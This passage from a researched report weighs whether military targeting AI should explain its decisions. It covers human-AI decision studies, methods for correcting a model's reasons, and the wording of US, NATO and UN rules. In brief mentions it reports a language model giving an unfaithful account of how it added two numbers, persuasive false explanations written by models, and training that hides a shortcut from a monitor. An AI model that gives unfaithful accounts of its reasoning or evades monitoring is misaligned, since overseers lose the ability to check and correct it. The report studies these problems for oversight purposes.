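| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right decisions in total | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong targets approved | 8 | 12 |
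| Average time per decision | 60 seconds | 75 seconds |

The total has improved, but four more wrong targets are on the strike list, and the review took 25 minutes longer. The total is a poor guide to whether the explanation helped, because rejecting a sound target usually causes a delay, while approving a clinic as a target kills people.

Asking people whether they trust the system or like its explanations is much easier. But an explanation that raised everyone's trust equally, whether the advice was right or wrong, would produce results like those in the right-hand column.

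### What DARPA found

DARPA's programme, which began in May 2017 and was planned to last four years, tried to measure more than trust. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe eleven teams that built explanation software and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, that studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Some developers modified neural networks to make their internal features easier for people to understand. Others built models that were readable from the start, or probed a finished model from outside, as LIME does.

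The evaluation plan had four conditions. Three groups used the new system with no explanations, full explanations, or partial explanations, which were included to test which parts were useful. A fourth group used a conventional system that couldn't explain itself, to check whether making a system explainable had made it worse. The teams could then measure users' satisfaction, how well users could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did their task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

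About 12,700 people had taken part in DARPA's explainable AI programme by 2021, some 10,800 of them without supervision. Turek's DARPA presentation from that year, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. The slides give no effect sizes, and the evaluation report they cite dates from May 2019, about halfway through the programme.

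In one study, researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example scans to explain why software had diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists were better at predicting the software's answer than at diagnosing the condition. This is a success if the aim is to understand the software, but treating the patient depends on knowing whether the lung has collapsed. Similarly, an officer who can predict that Maven will mark a building may not know whether it is a valid target.

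The same presentation suggests evaluating decisions that have no right answer by comparing an AI's choices with the range of choices made by trusted people. DARPA's In the Moment programme on battlefield triage, announced in 2022, pursued this idea. The programme examines whether an AI decides as trusted people would, which is a separate question from whether people can follow its reasons.

### Explaining a wrong answer

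In many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations helped, the AI was far better at the task than the people were. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, and the AI did so 87 per cent of the time. People helped by the AI reached 75 per cent, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the review or a short written argument for the logic question.

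When judging beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations showed no significant benefit in the other two tasks either.

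That average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to improve people's decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong. This seems to contradict DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, but the results on book reviews suggest how both could be true. Explanations of the AI's answers on book reviews improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to spot. An explanation can help people catch an error if they know enough to recognise a bad reason, but the officer looking at the clinic can't tell from a satellite image that the vehicles belong to patients.

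People's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its value. On the logic questions, 63 per cent of those who saw one of the expert-written forms of explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Danry and colleagues later tested deliberately false explanations that a language model had written about news headlines. These were more persuasive than honest explanations, and shifted people's beliefs more than a wrong "true" or "false" label alone. People found them less credible when the reason did not logically support the conclusion. But checking the logic takes time, and an explanation can be logical and still be false.

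In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. That average covers many kinds of explanation, so some may still help, but anyone selling one should have to show that it does.

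### When checking is cheap

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that the results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easier to check. The amount of money at stake also affected how much people over-relied on the AI.

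This fits DARPA's finding about difficult tasks. It is also a reason to prefer the line about the barracks entry to the printout of four thousand numbers, because an officer can check the line by opening a single record. But the language model's false reasons for marking the clinic were also easy to check, and easy checking helps only if the explanation identifies what actually produced the output.

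In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of forcing people to think about a decision, such as asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This reduced over-reliance on the AI, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. However, such methods take time. Later studies also found that they can make people less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and that users tend to find the systems less useful.

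### Against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens using a page of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise, always with a one-line reason. Some people saw the recommendation and reason at once, while others had to answer before seeing them and could then change their answer. A third group got a random mix of early advice, late advice and none.

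In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks with and without a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien. These are the results with the timer running.

| AI advice | Accuracy score | Seconds per alien | Inferior or wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Before the person's answer | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| After the person's answer | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |
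| Mixed | 0.65 | 44 | 65% |

People who had worked through timed blocks also kept answering quickly after the timer was gone. If staff officers do the same, habits they form on a day with 1,000 targets might persist on a day with 50.

In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave 316 new volunteers either a timer throughout or no timer. Without a timer, when the advice appeared made little difference. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were faster than the others but followed more of the inferior and wrong advice. Their accuracy was about the same, probably because they also accepted more of the good advice.

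Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice first offers the better trade-off under time pressure. That may be right when all mistakes are equally serious, but it is harder to accept for decisions about targets. Based on the table's figures, showing advice first would save 17 seconds per decision, or nearly five hours on 1,000 targets. If 20 of those recommendations were wrong, officers would approve about 11 of the wrong ones instead of 8. The figures come from puzzles about aliens and won't transfer exactly, but a commander would face the same kind of choice between speed and accuracy.

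People seem to stick with the first answer they have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. Rastogi and colleagues gave people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time were more likely to move away from wrong predictions. When Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's advice after they had answered, those with more time were more likely to drop their own answer and accept the advice. A hurried officer may therefore rely too much on advice that comes early and ignore advice that comes after they have reached their own answer.

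Swaroop and colleagues never showed participants the recommendation without the reason for it, so their experiments tested the effect of when advice appears, but not whether explaining it helped.

### Trauma doctors

Emergency doctors are closer to a targeting staff than online volunteers are, because they have trained to make grave decisions quickly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians on 12 cases based on real injured children. They listened to a report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a display collected the important facts as the report mentioned them and marked the abnormal ones. In others, it also gave a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

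Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the facts and a recommendation as with no AI, and they took no longer. The facts alone produced no clear improvement, but the study was too small to show that the recommendation made the difference. The recommendation often arrived too late to matter, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already moved on to the next case. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the recommendation in only 15 of the 306 decisions where it was correct.

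The answers they chose before the recommendation appeared were also more accurate in that condition, at 64 per cent compared with 56 per cent with no AI, so some of the improvement may have had another cause, such as chance or the particular cases.

Eighteen of the clinicians considered the AI's recommendations, and one said that even a wrong one was useful because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve ignored them. Several clinicians worried about what would happen if they overruled the AI and turned out to be wrong, and one junior surgeon admitted being more afraid to go against it. An officer whose superiors can see that the software recommended a target may feel similar pressure, which no wording on the display will remove.

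### Cadets and civilians

The best evidence on military judgement comes from a simple aircraft recognition test that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

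People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it leaves officers confident but not much better informed. Few people were at the top of the scale, though, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

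In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, compared with 9 per cent for the civilians. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

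Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they can't show that it does. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance and gave them good reason to take advice. The adjustment for skill partly corrects for this, but the groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart.

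The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the analysis seems to include cases in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after receiving correct advice would then appear to have rejected the advice. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But cadets identified 1,180 of the easier aircraft and received AI advice on roughly 44 per cent of them, or about 519, and the analysis includes 516, which is nearly all of those cases.

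Cadets did respond to a short statement about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. It is sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser, but doing so did not help the cadets here, because the experimenters had made the "tested" adviser no more accurate than the other. A supplier's claim that a system has been tested could mislead officers in the same way.

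None of this shows how officers respond to explanations, because the cadets received none. They were also students identifying drawings of aircraft, with no commander waiting and no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues mention a 2025 survey experiment in the US military, which found that respondents had cautious views about the proper use and oversight of AI. But people who express caution in a survey may not act cautiously when they have a long list to get through and little time.

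### What to put on the screen

For decisions that take seconds or a few minutes, the experiments support short displays that direct people to something they can check. The clinicians who helped Mastrianni and colleagues design a display wanted it to highlight abnormalities, show changes over time and keep everything else brief. A targeting display could highlight old data in the same way, by showing "barracks entry: eight years old, unconfirmed" in red. None of these experiments tested a line about provenance, so the case for including one rests on how little effort it takes to check.

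The order in which a display presents information may matter as much as the wording. If hurried people hold on to what they see first, the display should probably show the age of the evidence before the recommendation and its score. An officer who has already decided that the building is a barracks may give little weight to the date of the evidence.

A single reason takes less time to read than a chart of twenty reasons, and can be more useful if removing it would change the system's output. Software should find that reason by rerunning the system with inputs removed, not by asking a language model. If either of two inputs would be enough to produce the output, the display has to name both.

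Bansal and colleagues tested *reasons against*. When the AI's confidence was high, their display showed only the evidence for its answer. When its confidence was lower, the display also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. On the book and beer reviews, the display highlighted this opposing evidence for half of the examples, including seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People became less inclined to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out the right answer themselves. The display did not highlight opposing evidence for the eighth mistake, because the AI's confidence was high. A system relying on a clear but outdated record could be just as confident. A targeting system should therefore show the case against a target whenever the record is old or another source disagrees, however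 high the confidence score.

Showing the case against every target would soon become routine, so a designer might save officers' attention by showing an alarm only when evidence conflicts. But in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, when there was no time pressure, people who saw early advice only some of the time relied on it more than people who always saw it. The effect was not significant with a timer running. Officers might likewise accept a rare alarm too readily, which for a fixed target would usually mean an unnecessary delay.

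The greater danger is that officers will assume nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. Researchers call it an *error of omission* when people fail to act because the automation did not alert them. The cadet experiment could not measure such errors. Some of the staff who handled the Minab entry reportedly expected Maven to warn them about stale data. When no warning appears, the software may have checked the record against recent images and found no conflict, or it may have had no recent images to compare it with. The display should show which is the case, with a line such as "no conflict found, newest image seven years old".

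## Can repeated explanation and correction improve a system over time?

Some decisions are over before anyone can read even the best display, but people can still examine the explanation afterwards, correct what they find wrong, test the corrected system, put it back into use and repeat the process. An explanation that came too late for one strike might then prevent the same mistake in later ones.

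Thomas Kenney, chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, compared explainable AI to a Navy SEAL team having to explain its decisions after a deployment. According to the defence news site C4ISRNET, he expected future AI systems to make decisions by communicating with one another, perhaps with no human in charge, and wanted the algorithms to explain their own decisions. He said that at the time his command was instead asking engineers why they had coded an algorithm the way they did.

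The comparison with a SEAL debriefing is imperfect. SEALs remember the mission, an investigator can question them separately, and the debriefing may change what they do next time. A classifier keeps no memory of a decision, and explaining the decision doesn't change the classifier. To improve the classifier, somebody has to save the inputs and the software version, work out what went wrong, and retrain it.

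### One full cycle

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Classifiers do something similar when they rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in their training data.

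In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using images that recorded many wavelengths of light. The network was right 99 per cent of the time, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

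Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network identified infected samples largely from the agar, the jelly the leaf discs lay on. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. The network gave hardly any wrong answers, so correcting them would not have fixed this.

A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for the network's decision and marked the leaf tissue in each image. The researchers then retrained the network with a penalty for relying on anything else. The new heatmaps covered only the leaf and, for infected samples, often highlighted the spots. But accuracy, the usual measure of performance, fell to 95 per cent.

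To test this, the researchers replaced the background in the test images. When they filled it with the average values of the whole image, the original network was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and the corrected network was right 82 per cent of the time. When they used the average values of the background alone, the original network was right 81 per cent of the time and the corrected one 87 per cent.

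The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs. The network using these photographs still relied partly on the background under every setting the researchers tried, probably because colour photographs contain less information about the leaf.

Suppose a military classifier has learned to recognise missile launchers from photographs where most stand on concrete pads. It might do very well on test images from the same bases, then miss a launcher in a wood and mistake a fuel truck on a pad for a launcher. A force that accepted updates only if they raised the standard test score could reject one that corrected these errors.

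### Penalising a marked input

The penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Training adjusts a network's settings to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible. Normally the loss mostly measures wrong answers. Ross and colleagues added a term for wrong reasons:

loss = −Σₙₖ *yₙₖ* log *ŷₙₖ* + λ₁ Σₙᵢ ( *Aₙᵢ* × ∂/∂*xₙᵢ* Σₖ log *ŷₙₖ* )² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

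Here *ŷₙₖ* is the probability the network gives to class *k* for image *n*, and *yₙₖ* is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. *Aₙᵢ* is 1 if a person has marked pixel *i* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the middle term grows when a marked pixel affects the output. λ₁ sets how strongly the formula penalizes wrong reasons. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's parameters θ. Schramowski and colleagues applied the same penalty at a late layer of their network instead of to the pixels.

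Suppose training could produce one of three launcher classifiers, and someone has marked the concrete pad as irrelevant. With invented figures, and leaving out the last term, the loss would be:

| Classifier | Loss from wrong answers | Gradient on the pad | Total if λ₁ = 0 | Total if λ₁ = 10 | Total if λ₁ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the pad | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 160.05 |
| Uses the vehicle | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 2.70 |
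| Guesses | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without the penalty, training favours the classifier that uses the pad. With a moderate penalty, it favours the classifier that uses the vehicle. If the penalty is too large, training favours guessing, which Ross and colleagues also observed in practice.

One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was right on 99.6 per cent of the training images and 55 per cent of the test images. A network trained using the method, with the squares marked, did as well on the test as one that had never seen the squares, which scored 96 per cent.

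Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by checking which value works best on images held back from training. Ross and colleagues warn that this can mislead if those images contain the same false cue. They suggest making the first two terms about equal in size. A force would also need test images in which the cue is misleading or absent, such as empty pads and launchers in woods.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting presented CAIPI, a version that doesn't need access to the network's gradients. It is an example of *explanatory interactive learning*. The software picks a case and shows the user its answer and reasons, the user corrects either, and the software retrains. If the user marks part of an image as irrelevant, the software makes copies with that part scrambled and the label unchanged, then trains on those too. For the launchers,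 it could paste the same vehicle onto sand, grass and tarmac.

Schramowski and colleagues tried this on pictures of clothing with similar telltale squares. Adding one altered copy per image raised test accuracy from 48 to 82 per cent, and adding three raised it to 85. But a program simulated the user and marked every irrelevant part correctly, which no real officer will do.

Sometimes nobody knows what the right reason is, so Ross and colleagues also trained a series of networks, penalising each for relying on whatever the earlier ones had used. An expert could then compare networks that were about equally accurate for different reasons. On the digits, the second network already no longer depended on the squares, although nobody had pointed them out.

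### Letting users correct the reasons

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues wanted people without technical training to be able to make such corrections. In *explanatory debugging*, the software explains each prediction, and the user corrects it by editing the explanation.

Their prototype looked like an email program and sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball". It showed the words it used as bars, which users could raise, lower or delete, and they could add words of their own. The underlying calculation was simple enough to explain accurately:

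P(word | topic) = (actual + virtual uses of the word) ÷ (actual + virtual uses of all words)

Raising a word's bar made the software count the word as if it had appeared more often in messages on that topic. It rescaled this extra count as new messages arrived, so that an early correction wouldn't gradually lose its effect.

In the experiment, 77 people had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had started with only ten labelled messages. Those who could edit the explanations labelled 47 messages on average, while those who could only label messages labelled 182. The editors' classifiers scored 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the others, where 1 is perfect. The editors also scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how well they understood the software.

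Plain labelling did better, however, when Kulesza and colleagues reran the analysis using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The labellers' classifiers then scored 0.94 and the editors' 0.87, because the labellers had supplied far more examples. For the same number of actions, the editors' classifiers were always at least as good as the labellers'. Correcting reasons is therefore most promising when examples are scarce, as they would be for a vehicle the enemy has just introduced.

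### Marking a language model's steps

People can correct individual steps in a language model's written reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. They trained a second model on these marks and used it to choose among many solutions to each new problem. Its choice was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

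Correcting a system's explanations improves the arguments it gives, but doesn't show whether they are true accounts of how it reached its answers. Claude gave a false explanation of how it had added 36 and 59. That explanation would have got full marks, because every step is correct arithmetic. Officers marking the reasons for a target recommendation would have the same problem unless they could also rerun the system with inputs removed.

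### An after-action review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) adapted it for judging AI in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*. Their group at Oregon State University had worked on DARPA's explainability programme and found that people struggled to decide how to use the explanations. In an earlier experiment, described by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, 124 people predicted an AI's next move in a simple strategy game 14 times. There was no evidence that they got better with practice, whatever kind of explanation they saw.

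In the AI version of the review, a facilitator explains the setting and the system's objective. For each decision, the reviewers go over what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what they learned. At the end, they draw lessons from all the decisions together.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helps. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI, and showed them an AI losing a game based on *StarCraft II*. Everyone predicted the AI's next move, watched it, then looked for faults in a diagram of the moves the AI had considered and the results it predicted. In one fault, the AI predicted two new units of a certain type from a building that could produce only one per round. Half the participants also had to answer the review's questions about why the AI had acted as it did and what they would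 change. This half worked through the diagram one row at a time and could label each problem.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten known faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a known fault | 18% | 12% |

The review group found about three times as large a share of the faults as the comparison group did. Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The review group still missed more than three-quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had exaggerated some of them because people in pilot tests rarely noticed them.

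The review group did not report significantly more mental effort, though about a fifth of all participants skipped that questionnaire. However, the group spent significantly more time on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. People could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each decision. At that rate, one person would need 167 to 667 hours to review 1,000 target recommendations, so a force would have to choose which ones to examine.

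The experiment tested whether people could find faults in the AI player, but nobody retrained it on their reports. Engineers who treated each report as a correction would often have tried to fix something that wasn't one of the known faults.

### Corrections that are wrong

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) recommends collecting reports from many users, looking for patterns and then gathering more evidence before changing anything. In its experiment, retraining a model on the failures participants found could improve it. The paper notes that such reports work best where users can understand the input and see the output directly. Those conditions fit a photograph of a truck much better than a risk score computed from phone records.

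An officer can also be wrong about what counts as a good reason. Suppose officers mark the concrete pad as irrelevant, but the enemy keeps most of its launchers on pads. The correction removes a useful clue, and the classifier may perform worse in that country and better in the next one. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) cites an algorithm that tolerates some bad feedback. Its maximum number of mistakes depends on how often the teacher breaks the rules, but a staff would rarely know how often that happens.

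Kulesza and colleagues included an unlimited undo button in their prototype because users' corrections sometimes make predictions worse. A military system would need a similar feature, with a record of who made each correction and why, so that engineers could remove one correction and keep the others.

Officers' opinions are a poor measure of whether the corrections are working. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that people who gave more corrections to object-detection software judged it more harshly. Other studies have found that giving feedback increases trust, but according to the paper, they used tasks in which the right answer was partly a matter of taste.

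### When nobody learns the right answer

The sugar beet researchers knew which leaves they had infected, but a military force may be unable to confirm what it struck. The building may be rubble, and the people who could identify it may be dead or belong to the other side. A force also tends to investigate the sites it attacked, so it may learn about some false alarms but seldom about targets the classifier missed.

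The answer may also come too late. If a force replaces its model every month and an inquiry takes four months, the inquiry's findings describe a model that is four versions old. The new model may have the same fault, but somebody has to test for it. The findings also have to reach the engineers, which is unlikely if commanders restrict access to them, as Centcom did after Minab.

Repeated correction is better suited to the camp-guarding system described earlier, because an officer can check each alert with a camera within a minute. Over a few months, these checks could produce thousands of confirmed examples, most of them from mistakes that harmed nobody. Exercises can also supply correct answers, because the force knows where it parked its own vehicles. However, these may look and move differently from the enemy's.

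The enemy will also adapt. Once a classifier has learned to recognise launchers by their shape instead of the pad, an enemy who works this out can build decoys of that shape or cover the real launchers. Test images from last year would not reveal the problem. A force therefore has to keep collecting new test images and exclude them from training so that the results remain valid. Speeding up the cycle helps the force keep pace with the enemy but leaves less time to check each correction.

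### A better explanation or a better model

Training a model on corrected explanations can also improve the explanations without improving the model. Rewarding a language model for reasons that people approve of and penalising a classifier's heatmap both carry this risk. The heatmap penalty in the loss function applies to the gradient, which can be close to zero when a score is near its maximum. A network could in principle keep the penalty low by pushing its scores towards the maximum, and still rely on the pad.

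In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built images with known false cues to test whether several such training methods changed what a model did or only how its explanations looked. The results depended heavily on the method. Altering the training images according to people's markings gave the clearest gains, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, but only where the false cue could be separated from the object. That condition holds for a pad under a launcher but not for a haze that affects the whole image.

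*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that penalties worked when the false cue was correlated only with features the developers already knew about. Most failed when the cue was also correlated with something the developers had not identified, or when it was almost a copy of the right answer. The agar in the sugar beet images was close to that last case, which may partly explain why the colour network was so hard to correct.

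Penalising a cue can also lead a network to store it elsewhere. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines training that penalises a pattern of internal activity associated with a false cue. Its mathematical model predicts that the network will rebuild the cue in a different pattern. The paper tests such predictions on bird photographs and on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Many of the practical predictions held. Engineers who monitored only the original pattern could wrongly conclude that the cue was gone.

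The sugar beet researchers' last step is a good safeguard against all of this. Engineers can change the background, run the classifier again and see whether its answers change. They should use a kind of background that did not appear in training, since a network trained on images of launchers pasted onto sand and grass may still fail on snow.

### Approving the new version

Retraining changes a model, so test results for the old version may no longer apply. Suppose the old version classified 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one classifies 920 correctly. The new version might have fixed 50 mistakes and introduced 30. If most of the new mistakes are images of clinics that the old version recognised, the force should not install the new version, even though its total is higher. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case and rerun every past failure to check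 that it hasn't returned.

Someone then has to approve the new version before it goes into use, and some changes may also require another legal review. A full review of every monthly update may be unrealistic. A force could set limits in advance, for example by allowing quick approval if the new version performs no worse on any protected type of building, and requiring a full review otherwise. It should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

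Repeated explanation and correction cannot improve a system without adequate records. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which adapts hospitals' regular reviews of deaths and complications to failures of medical AI, warns that reviewers may be unable to find out which version was running, what instructions it had, or where its data came from. This is most likely when a vendor controls the software or updates it often, and both are true of the commercial models that armed forces now use. The paper recommends reviewing the failure anyway and recording the missing information as a weakness in its own right. Nobody has yet tested its framework in practice.

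It also warns that a review will describe failures without preventing them unless someone is accountable for acting on it. Nobody corrected the targeting database after the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school.

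## Must a military AI system explain itself, or is tested reliability enough?

If a military tests and corrects an AI system for long enough, the system could end up nearly always right for reasons nobody can state. Some philosophers and officers think such a system would be good enough to fight with. Others want a reason for each decision, or at least for each target. Military rules mostly don't settle this disagreement, because they require "understanding" without specifying what people have to understand.

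### What the rules ask for

The law of armed conflict does not mention explanations. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilian. According to the UN mission, the US broke this duty at Minab. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible at the time, given both military and humanitarian considerations. An officer in almost any headquarters has time to read that a barracks entry is eight years old, so the duty arguably already requires officers to read this if the software can show it. The duty can't require anyone to trace the circuits of a neural network before each strike.

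Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law also sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain a force may use AI. National and alliance policies go further, though governments can change them more easily than a treaty.

| Policy | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US AI ethics principles (2020) | "Traceable" AI: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods and data sources are open to audit | The 2023 directive applies them to weapons |
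| US directive on autonomy in weapons (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an interface that trained operators readily understand | In effect in May 2026 |
| NATO AI strategy (2021) | "Explainability and traceability": AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent | NATO kept the principle when it revised the strategy in 2024 |
| UK defence AI policy (2022) | Relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs | A 2024 directive tells the defence ministry how to apply it |

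Some form of the word "appropriate" appears in all four. Lyngaas notes that the US directive leaves the word's meaning open to interpretation. A supplier could probably satisfy the traceable principle by documenting its data and methods well, without giving a reason for any target. The directive covers weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to software such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. The 2020 principles do cover such software, but it is unclear how much they still matter under a Pentagon strategy that requires new models within 30 days of release.

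The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That demand covers a weapon's effects, not the reasons for each of its decisions. In a working paper for the UN talks of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) describes adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A decision to target a tank needs less explanation than a decision to target a building, because a building's use can change from military to civilian, such as when it becomes a clinic.

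### How "explainable" left the UN text

The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern lethal autonomous weapons, so an agreement would not cover Maven or Lavender, which leave the attack to people. The group of government experts holding the talks works by consensus, so a single state can block a phrase.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, does not use the word "explainable". It would prohibit the use of a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It asks states to ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. States should also test the weapon, train its users so that they understand its capabilities and limitations, and provide "understandable human-machine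 interfaces". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph containing the interface provision in its *Statement on Box V* (2026).

That phrase comes closest to requiring an explanation, but a display can be easy to understand without giving reasons, such as a red box around a truck with the word "hostile". A thoroughly tested black box could meet every requirement in the draft. One provision even favours testing over explanation. It would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters through learning in the field, because the weapon might then no longer behave like the one that was tested.

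By the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the draft had gained a subparagraph asking for systems to be reliable, predictable, explainable and traceable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) provides an automatic, unofficial transcript of the debate on 2 September. Mexico, Peru and Spain supported the new words. Australia said a system needed to be explainable enough to inform human judgement, and joined France, Singapore and Japan in asking for a qualifier such as "adequately". The British delegate said that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning. She suggested keeping only "explainable", because "traceable" in technical use means that someone can reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, which is close to explainability.

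A speaker from Utrecht University thought the labels mattered less than the substance, and proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. Such logs might help an investigator more than a label would, because they can show what happened even when nobody can explain why.

The next morning the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision that kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but not "explainable", nearly the reverse of the British suggestion. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations thought the paragraph's terms had no shared interpretation. He had also changed a requirement from ensuring that people understand a weapon to ensuring that they *can* understand it, reasoning that understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

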